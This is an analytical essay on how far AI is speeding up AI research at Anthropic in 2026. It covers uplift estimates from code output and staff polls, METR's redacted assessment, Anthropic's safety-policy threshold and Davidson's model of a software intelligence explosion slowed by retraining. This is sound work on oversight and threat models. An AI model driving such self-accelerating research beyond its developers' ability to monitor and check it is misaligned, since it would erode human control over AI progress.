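It also can't show that the extra code was worth writing. If other work were a strict bottleneck, researchers who used their time well would have no reason to write more than twice as much code. Kwa concludes from the eightfold rise that the bottleneck isn't strict, but the rise could equally mean that it is strict and much of the code is surplus. People may write the extra code because it takes little effort and is fun, or because the company needs it for its products. Kwa's data covers everyone who contributes code at Anthropic, including people whose work doesn't advance research.

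He tests some of these objections. If AI speeds up important code much less than routine code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, the trial's rough central estimate, the uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suspects that researchers may be producing only about 2.5 times as much real code, which gives an uplift of 1.6 in the simplest model. The assumed share of coding matters just as much. With eight times the code, a share of 30% gives an uplift of 1.9 and a share of 70% gives 4.3.

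Kwa still thinks about 2.5 is a reasonable central estimate. He points out that AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the baseline, so more verbose code can't explain most of the later rise to 8. He also assumed that AI helps only with coding. If AI makes other work 1.3 times faster, his simplest estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2.

Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how its researchers divide their time, which Chan and colleagues recommend that labs track. If the researchers still spend half their time coding, Kwa's simplest model is about right. Comparing samples of old and new code, with every unnecessary line removed, would also help.

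### Adding computing power

Faster researchers still need chips for their experiments. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, proposes a rule of thumb for this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026:

rate of AI R&D progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here means how fast the researchers work, so an uplift of 4 in Kwa's strict sense quadruples it. Greenblatt thinks hiring four times as many researchers would help much less. Progress becomes four times as fast if labour and compute both quadruple, but only about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55) if labour alone does, because researchers then have many more ideas than they can test.

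The effect on overall AI progress is smaller still. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of that progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster research doesn't enlarge. A fourfold uplift therefore makes overall AI progress about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.1 + 1/3).

The next table applies Greenblatt's rule to several values of uplift, with research compute held fixed. The last column shows how much the result changes if the exponent on labour is 0.3 or 0.7, both of which he considers somewhat plausible.

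| Uplift | Where it comes from | AI R&D progress | All AI progress | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Greenblatt's guess in April 2026 | 1.3× | 1.2× | 1.1–1.2× |
| 2.5 | Kwa's central estimate | 1.7× | 1.4× | 1.2–1.6× |
| 3.5 | needed to double AI R&D progress | 2.0× | 1.7× | 1.3–1.9× |
| 4 | staff poll, taken literally | 2.1× | 1.8× | 1.3–2.1× |
| 5.3 | needed to double all AI progress | 2.5× | 2.0× | 1.4–2.5× |

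The rule describes the speed at one moment. It leaves out the diminishing returns that come as good ideas get harder to find, and Greenblatt doesn't expect it to hold for changes above a factor of about 30.

Growth in computing power speeds up research on top of any help from AI. Kwa assumes that compute triples every year, which alone would make research about 1.6 times (3^0.45) as fast each year. If a lab's compute grew eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.5, research would run about five times as fast. AI help would account for only a factor of two, so a lab could progress very fast before its AI R&D acceleration reached 2.

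### The claimed fourfold gain from Mythos

In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic reported the fourfold productivity gain and called it consistent with its own experience of the model. According to Greenblatt, if that meant a fourfold uplift in the strict sense, AI progress at Anthropic would already be running 1.75 times as fast, close to the doubling that the company treats as a dramatic acceleration. He said he would then have cut his median estimates of the time until AI automates coding, from 4 years to about 1.3, and the time until AI matches people at AI research and development, from 5 years to about 2.5.

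He didn't believe it. He estimated an uplift of about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, though he had little confidence in either number. He also thought well-informed Anthropic employees would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

Part of the difference may come from Anthropic's choice of question. It asked about output on projects that people would have worked on regardless, which is close to asking how much longer the same work would take by hand. For example, a researcher might use AI to finish an important experiment and a set of dashboards in a 40-hour week. By hand, the experiment would have taken 60 hours and the dashboards 100, so she can truthfully report a fourfold gain. But without AI she would have skipped the dashboards. If they were worth little, AI made her only 1.5 times as fast at the important work.

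Greenblatt's definition avoids this problem by having staff compare their present situation with one in which they get no AI help but work several times faster. The comparison is odd, though. As a commenter on Redwood Research's blog points out, people who worked four times faster would still be slower at coding than AI, so they would do a different mix of work than staff do now.

Greenblatt also questioned how Anthropic estimated the effect of productivity on the pace of progress. The company wrote that uplift would have to be roughly ten times higher to double its overall pace. Taken literally, that means an uplift of 40. Under Greenblatt's rule, an uplift of 40 would make AI progress more than five times as fast. It would only double progress if the exponent on labour were about 0.25, which is lower than anything he considers plausible. By his reading, the model published by the AI Futures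 Project, a forecasting group, requires an uplift of about 8 to double progress. He asked Anthropic either to publish its own model or to make clear that the survey mostly captured impressions.

### How well people judge their own speed-up

People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial, METR had experienced open-source developers work on real tasks in their own projects and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20%, but it had slowed them down by about 20%. This result is out of date as a measure of AI, since the developers used models from early 2025 and some had little experience with them, but it is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

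METR repeated the trial with newer models and found that AI now made developers faster, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), but it couldn't determine by how much. METR explained in February 2026 that many developers no longer wanted to do half of their tasks without AI, even at $50 an hour, so the trial lost the people who expected the most from AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Both effects probably made the measured speed-up too small. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret.

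Estimates from other methods vary widely. In January 2026, METR had a language model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. These estimates cover only tasks that people chose to give to AI, so they tend to overstate the speedup across a whole job.

In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work, rather than the amount they did. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied this value by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to reach 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. The March 2026 estimate is half of what Anthropic's staff reported for the same month, although the groups, models and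 questions all differed.

In a May 2026 review, METR also examined how Anthropic had used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, which covered models up to Opus 4.6. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the risk from automated research because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing could have influenced the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but based that on other evidence, including its own tests.

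The poll on Mythos Preview had 130 respondents, so sample size is less of a concern, but a larger sample doesn't make people better at judging their own speed. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic no longer relied on a figure like 4. It judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). By Greenblatt's rule, that would put uplift below about 3.5, which is consistent with both his estimate and Kwa's. METR's November assessment instead measured how fast the models themselves had improved.

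## METR's measurement of Anthropic's pace in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. On the company's chart of AECI scores, Mythos Preview was about 8 points above Opus 4.6. At the earlier pace, a gain of that size would have taken about six months. The gain could have been a single jump, with progress then continuing at the old rate, or the start of a faster trend.

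The first argument for a single jump was Mythos Preview's size. Leaked information pointed to a new tier of Anthropic models, larger than Opus, and a lab can't repeat the gain from moving up a size until it moves up again. Anthropic credited Mythos Preview's gain to its human researchers but gave no details. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend line through Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error. If Anthropic had become faster at everything, some of the improvement should have appeared in Opus 4.7.

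The evidence for a faster trend came from lines that Anthropic fitted to its AECI scores. With the break at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, AECI rose by 15.5 points a year before the break and 28.8 after it. With the break at Opus 4.6, the rate went from 15.7 to 67.4. The second result is weak because Mythos Preview was the only model after that break, so any jump in its score would have produced a steep line. Epoch AI's test of reasoning models used a curve that can separate a jump from a change of slope, but such a curve needs several models on each side of the break. Opus 4.7 wasn't strong evidence against a faster trend either, because it came out only about seven weeks after staff got an early version of Mythos Preview, too soon for that model to have helped much.

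Revenue growth was similarly hard to interpret. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Growth in the total sped up largely because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year, made up more of it, while OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold.

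A few more months of scores would distinguish a jump from a faster trend. The table shows how far Anthropic's best model should be above the old trend of 15.5 points a year under each explanation. The second row uses the rate that METR later estimated.

| Explanation | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single jump at Mythos Preview | 6 points | 6 points |
| 1.9 times the old pace since October 2025 | 7 points | 14 points |

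In April the two were nearly impossible to tell apart, but by October they differ by 8 points, the same gap as between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

According to Bot Mutiny, METR had a small team at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed benchmark scores, headcount and records of how staff used AI. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic also gave the team measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute it used in each domain, its own analyses of AI speed-ups, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

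*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the evaluators neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models and worked from records and interviews instead. Their figures for those models therefore depend on Anthropic's own tests.

METR published its assessment on 5 November. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on removed information. Bot Mutiny says readers can't see key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of the bottlenecks and forecasts.

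Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could speed up other AI developers. This is plausible, since a lab that had found a way to work faster would be giving its method away. But it also means that outsiders are least likely to get the evidence most relevant to whether AI progress is speeding up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa.

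The missing material might not resolve the question. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

The process also had three smaller problems. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions. Bot Mutiny reports all three problems, which METR itself disclosed.

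### How much faster

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure close to 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised the team. They based this estimate on the redacted evidence as well as on benchmarks. The table compares it with the results from AECI scores alone and converts each into months of progress at the old pace.

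| Estimate | Pace relative to the old one | Old-pace progress in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 to 3 plausible) | 24 months (16 to 36) |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 23 months (18 to 34) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 months |
| AECI, with all developers' models | 1.4 | 17 months |

The 95% interval understates the total uncertainty. It covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa points out, and leaves out the choice of which models to fit.

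The wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, comes from different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. AECI has no natural unit, so these assumptions determine how much progress a point represents. For example, suppose each of two new models solves ten more tasks than the model before it. If the tasks are evenly spaced in difficulty, both models made the same progress, but if the harder tasks are spaced further apart, the second model made more progress and the trend is accelerating. Most of the alternatives METR tried fitted the data about equally well, so METR can't tell from the scores which spacing is right. The tests are also becoming too easy for the newest models, which makes the top of the scale especially uncertain.

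According to Bot Mutiny, METR gives two possible reasons why the figure drops to 1.4 when it includes other developers. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would mean part of its later gain was catching up. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other labs' models. In that case, the other labs' earlier scores overstated their models' abilities, and the 1.4 understates how much progress has sped up. The first reason would weaken the case for the 1.9 and the second would strengthen it, but METR didn't choose between them.

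Even the lowest figure is above 1, so the scores suggest some acceleration, but they don't show that the pace roughly doubled. Readers have to rely on METR's judgment for that claim, which is based on evidence they can't see.

All of these figures describe the rate of capability gain, which can double without any model arriving sooner. METR gave no figures for individual stages of training, so we can't tell whether pretraining, for instance, has become faster. The rate also applies only to tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers, and METR considers the link to broader abilities uncertain.

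### The effect of unreleased models

As Mowshowitz noted, the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos, so they would have left the question from the spring open. Including recent internal models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. According to Brinsa, the internal models also made a lasting change in the trend more plausible than a one-time jump.

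Internal models matter here because public models lag behind them. If Anthropic's best internal model was 14 points above the old trend in October, and the best public model trailed it by about 5 points, the average gap during 2026, the public model would have been only about 9 points above the trend. That is closer to the 6 points that a single jump predicts than to 14. An outsider with only noisy public scores could easily have mistaken a faster trend for a single jump.

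Many forecasters hadn't expected progress to speed up so much. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either. In late September, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

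METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the current pace is twice the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. The guess is for October 2026, not the whole preceding year. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, so if AI's share grew over time, its average over the twelve months behind the 1.9 figure must have been below 80%.

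According to Brinsa, one interviewed researcher said that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never got done, and that people now tried many more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it came from AI, and outsiders can't see the evidence behind METR's 80% figure.

METR confidently ruled out one alternative explanation for the acceleration, faster growth in training compute. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers saw "signs of life", as Bot Mutiny notes. To the extent that AI caused the acceleration, it did so mostly by helping people work faster.

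### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Her calculation has three steps.

The first step separates software from training compute, since faster research improves only the software. Let *s* be the share of the old rate of progress that came from better software, and *x* the factor by which software progress has sped up. If training compute keeps growing as before, overall progress doubles when

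s·x + (1 − s) = 2, so x = 1 + 1/s

Software progress has to be 2.5 times as fast if software accounted for two thirds of the old progress, and 3 times as fast if it accounted for half. These values match Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and how much AI contributed to it are uncertain.

The second step accounts for the chips that experiments need. Cotra uses a production function like the one described earlier, with equal weight on labour and research compute. If research compute stays on its old path, software progress grows with the square root of labour. For software progress to be two to three times as fast, labour must be four to nine times as productive. Under Greenblatt's rule, which gives labour slightly more weight, it must be 3.5 to 7.4 times as productive.

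In the third step, Cotra accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Before AI helped much, labs kept up a steady pace by adding people and chips every year. A lab that moves faster uses up the easy ideas sooner, so its research effort has to grow faster too. Hiring can't supply that growth, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising for the lab to hold its new pace.

Cotra doesn't give a formula for this step, but an example with an invented growth rate shows how much it can matter. Suppose a lab once had to double its total research effort every year to keep software improving steadily. If software now improves 2.5 times as fast, research effort has to double 2.5 times a year. Extra people and chips still provide one of those doublings, so AI has to provide the other 1.5. AI adds only to labour, which has half the weight in total research effort, so the uplift has to double three times a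 year.

| Time at the faster pace | Uplift needed |
|---|---|
| At the start | 6 |
| After 3 months | 11 |
| After 6 months | 18 |
| After 12 months | 50 |

Cotra estimates an uplift of perhaps 10 after several months of acceleration, but says that substantially more or less is plausible. The example gives a similar number after three months but a far higher one after a year, so the estimate depends heavily on when AI began to cause the acceleration. The example also shows that if uplift stopped rising, progress would gradually fall back from twice the old pace as ideas became harder to find.

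Saying that uplift is 10 is a very strong claim. Cotra compares it to a researcher who thinks, reads and talks ten times as fast, and so lives through ten days for every day that passes for everyone else. A team of ten people would get much less done than that researcher.

She finds support in informal Slack polls, in which Anthropic staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average in October. According to Brinsa, METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People voted with emoji reactions, and, as in the earlier surveys, they judge their own speed badly.

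A trial with a fixed task avoids that problem, because participants can't inflate the result by doing extra work of little value. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

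The pilot compares two models released four months apart and didn't measure the uplift over working without AI. Multiplying its result by the speed-up of about 2.5 that Anthropic staff reported for Opus 4.6 gives a rough estimate of 4.5 for Fable 5, and about 8 if a newer internal model brought another improvement of the same size. An uplift near 10 in October isn't absurd, but it requires the gain on one script to carry over to a researcher's whole job. Making code run faster is the kind of task where AI helps most, because a computer can score every attempt.

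Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's code output, described above, gave a central estimate of about 2.5 for the second quarter of 2026. His figure and Cotra's are for different months, but both could be right only if uplift rose fourfold in about five months.

### The case for research compute

The acceleration may not require such a large uplift. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive should also give them more chips, and that this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

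His argument uses Greenblatt's rule from Redwood Research. If AI multiplies labour by K and the lab multiplies research compute by C, software progress grows by a factor of

K^0.55 × C^0.45

Each extra chip becomes more valuable when researchers can try more ideas, because its value is proportional to (K/C)^0.55. If the price of compute doesn't change, the lab should keep adding chips until K/C returns to its old level, so C should grow by the same factor as K. Software progress then grows by that factor too, since K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K.

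On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of this growth and compute 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, applies this split to the 80% that METR attributes to AI, which gives 44 percentage points to AI and 36 to research compute. The remaining 20% is unexplained.

The next table shows how much this changes the uplift needed. It again assumes that two thirds of the old progress came from software and leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

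| What changed | Software progress | All AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI uplift of 5.3, research compute on its old path | 2.5× | 2.0× |
| AI uplift of 2.5, research compute 2.5 times its old path | 2.5× | 2.0× |
| AI uplift of 2.5 alone | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| Extra research compute alone | 1.5× | 1.3× |

With extra chips, an uplift of 2.5, Kwa's central estimate, is enough to double overall progress. Tadepalli's account can therefore explain METR's result without a dramatic rise in uplift since the spring.

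Part of the disagreement over AI's share is about how to assign credit. In the second row of the table, the lab gains 1.5 times the old rate of software progress. Removing only AI would eliminate about two thirds of that gain, and removing only the extra chips would eliminate more than half. These losses add up to more than 100% because AI and chips each make the other more useful. If the lab bought the chips only because AI had made them worth buying, one could credit AI with the whole gain. METR may have counted it that way, and according to Barlark, Tadepalli suggests this too. In that case, METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% could describe the same events.

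They disagree about the facts if Anthropic didn't add much research compute. Only growth beyond the old trend counts, because the old pace already reflected steady growth in compute. If research compute used to triple every year, as Kwa assumes, it must have grown about 7.5-fold in the year to October 2026 for Tadepalli's account to hold. That is possible for a company whose revenue had been growing tenfold a year. METR's finding on training compute doesn't settle whether research compute grew that much, because the way a lab divides its chips between training runs and experiments can change.

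Tadepalli's main assumption is that extra compute doesn't get more expensive, which he concedes is probably false. Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them from training and paying customers. If the cost rises steeply, Anthropic would add less compute, and more of the credit would go to AI. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of an additional unit rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling of research compute. Anthropic might also have been slow to move its chips, but that would mean it made less than a third of the ideal adjustment in a full year, which he finds hard to believe.

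AI's share of the credit would also be larger if labour had a weight of 90% in research and compute 10%. Barlark reports Tadepalli's reply that, by Epoch AI's estimates, labs spend less on staff than on research compute, which suggests a weight on labour below 55%. If labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than Greenblatt's rule assumes, AI's share stays below 75% even when additional compute becomes four times as expensive with each doubling.

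This is a good argument about what a lab ought to do, but it isn't evidence of what Anthropic did. The interviews offer some support, since one researcher described being "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute" and no longer on code. But the remark could also mean that Anthropic couldn't get enough chips. Quarterly figures for research compute would distinguish the two explanations, but Anthropic hasn't published them.

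*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Tadepalli thinks the finding holds because Anthropic can keep adding research compute. If he is right, progress could slow when chips run short, and a legal cap on research compute would slow it more than one would expect from METR's 80% figure.

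### Public and private wording in August

Anthropic had already assessed its own pace in its August 2026 risk report. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below twofold, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered an overall speed-up of more than twofold plausible.

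METR read both versions. It calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording wasn't false, since it matched Anthropic's central estimate. But nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and the public version didn't indicate that the result was so close to 2.

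The difference mattered because 2 is the level at which Anthropic's safety policy treats AI-driven progress as dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

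In its May review of the February report, METR (2026) asked for indicators that would give earlier warning. Anthropic had such indicators by the summer, but the public version of its August report contained less information about them than the private version.

METR's review appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date of the models it discussed. At 29 AECI points a year, Anthropic's best model would have gained about 9 points in that time, slightly more than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

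### Anthropic's own threshold

The threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the company's safety measures to what its models can do. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI doing part of that research, not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

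In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed it.

METR's estimate alone doesn't settle that because its baseline differs from the policy's. METR compares the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace. Even the average is uncertain, since Anthropic's fits put the old trend at between 13.6 and 15.7 points a year. The recent pace of 29 points a year is 2.1 times the lower figure and 1.8 times the higher one.

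Whether the second condition is met depends on the dispute over research compute. If Tadepalli is right that the extra chips count separately, AI's contribution would have raised overall progress to only about 1.4 times the old pace. A doubling that came largely from extra compute might not meet the condition, although the word "plausibly" gives Anthropic a lot of discretion.

The policy applies if the pace has already doubled or if the company expects it to, so a forecast that the next models will double it would be enough to trigger the policy, even if the current models' scores remained inconclusive.

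## Tom Davidson's model of retraining each generation from scratch

A lab has to train each new model before anyone can use it. If a training run takes three months and each model helps build the next, the lab can train at most four generations a year, even if AI finds better algorithms every day.

In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, tentatively concludes that retraining would delay the explosion but not stop it. A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI that improves AI software makes progress faster and faster without needing more chips. Davidson estimates that retraining makes the explosion take about 20% longer if labs gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up, and two to three times as long if runs are still long when AI takes over the research.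 He calls the work a rough research note.

### How long training runs last

Davidson assumed that a frontier run takes about three months. The best data come from Epoch AI, which looked at 38 language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out. It fitted a line to the logarithm of their training times and found that run length had grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5).

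In a comment on the essay *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, Epoch AI says that training runs for a broader set of models lengthened at a similar rate, about 30% a year over a decade. It gives Meta's Llama 3 as an example of a large model, with training that took up to 90 days. If runs had kept lengthening by a factor of 1.4 a year since Llama 3 came out in 2024, they would last more than six months by the end of 2026. This is only an extrapolation, and Davidson's three months could be about right or much too short.

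The stages after pretraining can be much quicker. OpenAI had finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud by late March 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. It released the model as GPT-5.5 on 23 April (Axios, *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, 2026), so post-training, final tests and launch preparations took about a month.

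Epoch AI doesn't expect runs to keep getting longer, because a lab that starts later can use better chips and algorithms for the whole run. Suppose chips and algorithms together improve at a rate *g*, and a run starts at time *s* and must end by a deadline *T*. Its effective compute is proportional to

e^(g·s) × (T − s)

which is largest when the run lasts 1/*g*. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* first worked this out for chips alone. With *g* at 0.281 a year, the best length was 3.55 years. The newer analysis adds algorithms, which improve about threefold a year, and has chips improving 1.35-fold. Then *g* is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the longest worthwhile run is 8.6 months (90% interval 6.1 to 14.2). On the current trend, runs would reach that length around May 2027, though any date from August 2025 to September 2029 is plausible.

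*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* tested the original model against real training runs. The lengths of the runs were consistent with all of the model's upper bounds except the shortest, but the data didn't support the model's account of how researchers choose a run's length. Epoch AI still defends the argument as an upper limit and says that labs also consider other factors.

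The formula's upper limit on training time matters for Davidson's question because it falls as research speeds up. If algorithms improved 2.5 times as fast as Epoch AI estimates, the longest worthwhile run would fall from 8.6 months to 3.9, and if they improved ten times as fast, to about a month. A lab that trained for longer than the limit would end up with a worse model than if it had started later.

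### The growth model

Davidson used a standard model from the economics of innovation. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write it as

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

where *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ sets how much extra labour helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. (Davidson is one of the paper's authors, so it isn't an independent check on his work.)

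Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research labour (*E*) grows in proportion to the level of software (*A*). Substituting *E* = *kA* into the equation makes the growth rate of software proportional to *A*^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and progress accelerates. The growth rate then doubles each time software doubles 1/(λ − β) times.

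Davidson's median estimate is that software has to double about five times before its pace of improvement doubles, but he thinks the number could be as low as two or above ten. Chan and colleagues use newer estimates, with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, which give 2.6 doublings. Their value for λ is suspicious, since it means that twice as many researchers make more than twice as much progress. The economist Charles Jones, who introduced the equation, expected λ to be at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. One possible explanation is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so the estimate of λ includes some of the effect of the added computing power.

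Davidson then adds training as a separate step. The lab first improves its software, then uses it to train a new model. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the lab has to halve the time both steps take. Five doublings of software are enough to halve the research step, but the lab can shorten the training run only by giving up some capability.

### Shorter runs or stronger models

Suppose a lab's training algorithms become four times as efficient and its number of chips stays the same. If its last run took 100 days, it can now choose between these options:

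| Length of the next run | Effective compute, relative to the last model |
|---|---|
| 100 days | 4× |
| 50 days | 2× |
| 25 days | the same |

Halving the length of a training run halves the computing power it uses, which also halves the gain in effective compute. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives the example of a lab with a 30-fold gain in efficiency, which could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still have a tenfold gain left for a stronger model. Eth and Davidson expect labs to choose shorter runs during such an explosion, because a model that takes months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished.

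Halving the length of a training run therefore uses up one doubling of software efficiency. In Davidson's median case, the pace of the whole cycle doubles after six such doublings instead of five, because five go to making the models more capable and one goes to making training faster.

Retraining always adds one doubling, whatever the starting number. This is why it can't stop the acceleration in his model. If the pace would have doubled after five doublings, it still doubles after six, and then again after another six. The added doubling matters more when progress would otherwise have accelerated very quickly:

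| Doublings needed without retraining | With retraining | Increase in total time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (Davidson's median) | 6 | 19% |
| 2.6 (newer estimates) | 3.6 | 34% |
| 1 (a very aggressive case) | 2 | 71% |

The last column adds up the time for all doublings and assumes that the first takes equally long with and without retraining.

Davidson assumes that research stops while the lab trains a model, though in practice the two overlap, which reduces the delay. He also assumes that a lab can always use lower computing needs to shorten a training run. But some training steps have to happen in order, and Davidson says retraining could slow the intelligence explosion much more if more efficient algorithms don't reduce the number of those steps.

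### The spreadsheet model

Davidson also simulated an explosion. The simulation begins just after a lab has trained an AI that can do all of its research, in a run that took 100 days and 10^29 operations. The lab then uses the same chips to improve on that AI. In the version without retraining, the lab uses all of the chips to search for better algorithms, and each discovery takes effect immediately. In the version with retraining, it uses half of the chips for the search and the other half to keep training the AI.

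At first the training barely helps, because a few weeks add little to a 100-day run. As algorithms improve, each additional day of training adds more effective compute. Effective training compute reaches 1.6 times its starting value after 60 days, 2.5 times after 100 days and 13 times after 200 days. These figures come from Davidson's table, but his text gives a factor of 100 after 200 days. The AI's research output grows in proportion to effective training compute.

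The next table shows how many months pass before software becomes infinitely good in the model. In reality it would reach some limit earlier.

| Doublings needed for the pace to double | No retraining | 30-day initial run | 100-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | not given | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

With a 100-day initial run, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than 10 months unless the parameters are extreme. With a 30-day initial run, it takes about twice as long as it would without retraining, and more than 7 months unless the parameters are extreme. The bottom row uses extreme parameters and also starts with software that doubles every two weeks, compared with about six weeks in the top row.

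These delays are far longer than the 20% from the theoretical analysis because the simulation starts with long training runs. Davidson assumes that software is already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025, yet the lab still needs 100 days to train a model. In the theoretical analysis, the lab would have shortened its runs as progress sped up, and a tenfold speed-up would have cut a 100-day run to 10 days. The simulation fits better if AI takes over research suddenly, and the theoretical analysis fits better if the change is gradual.

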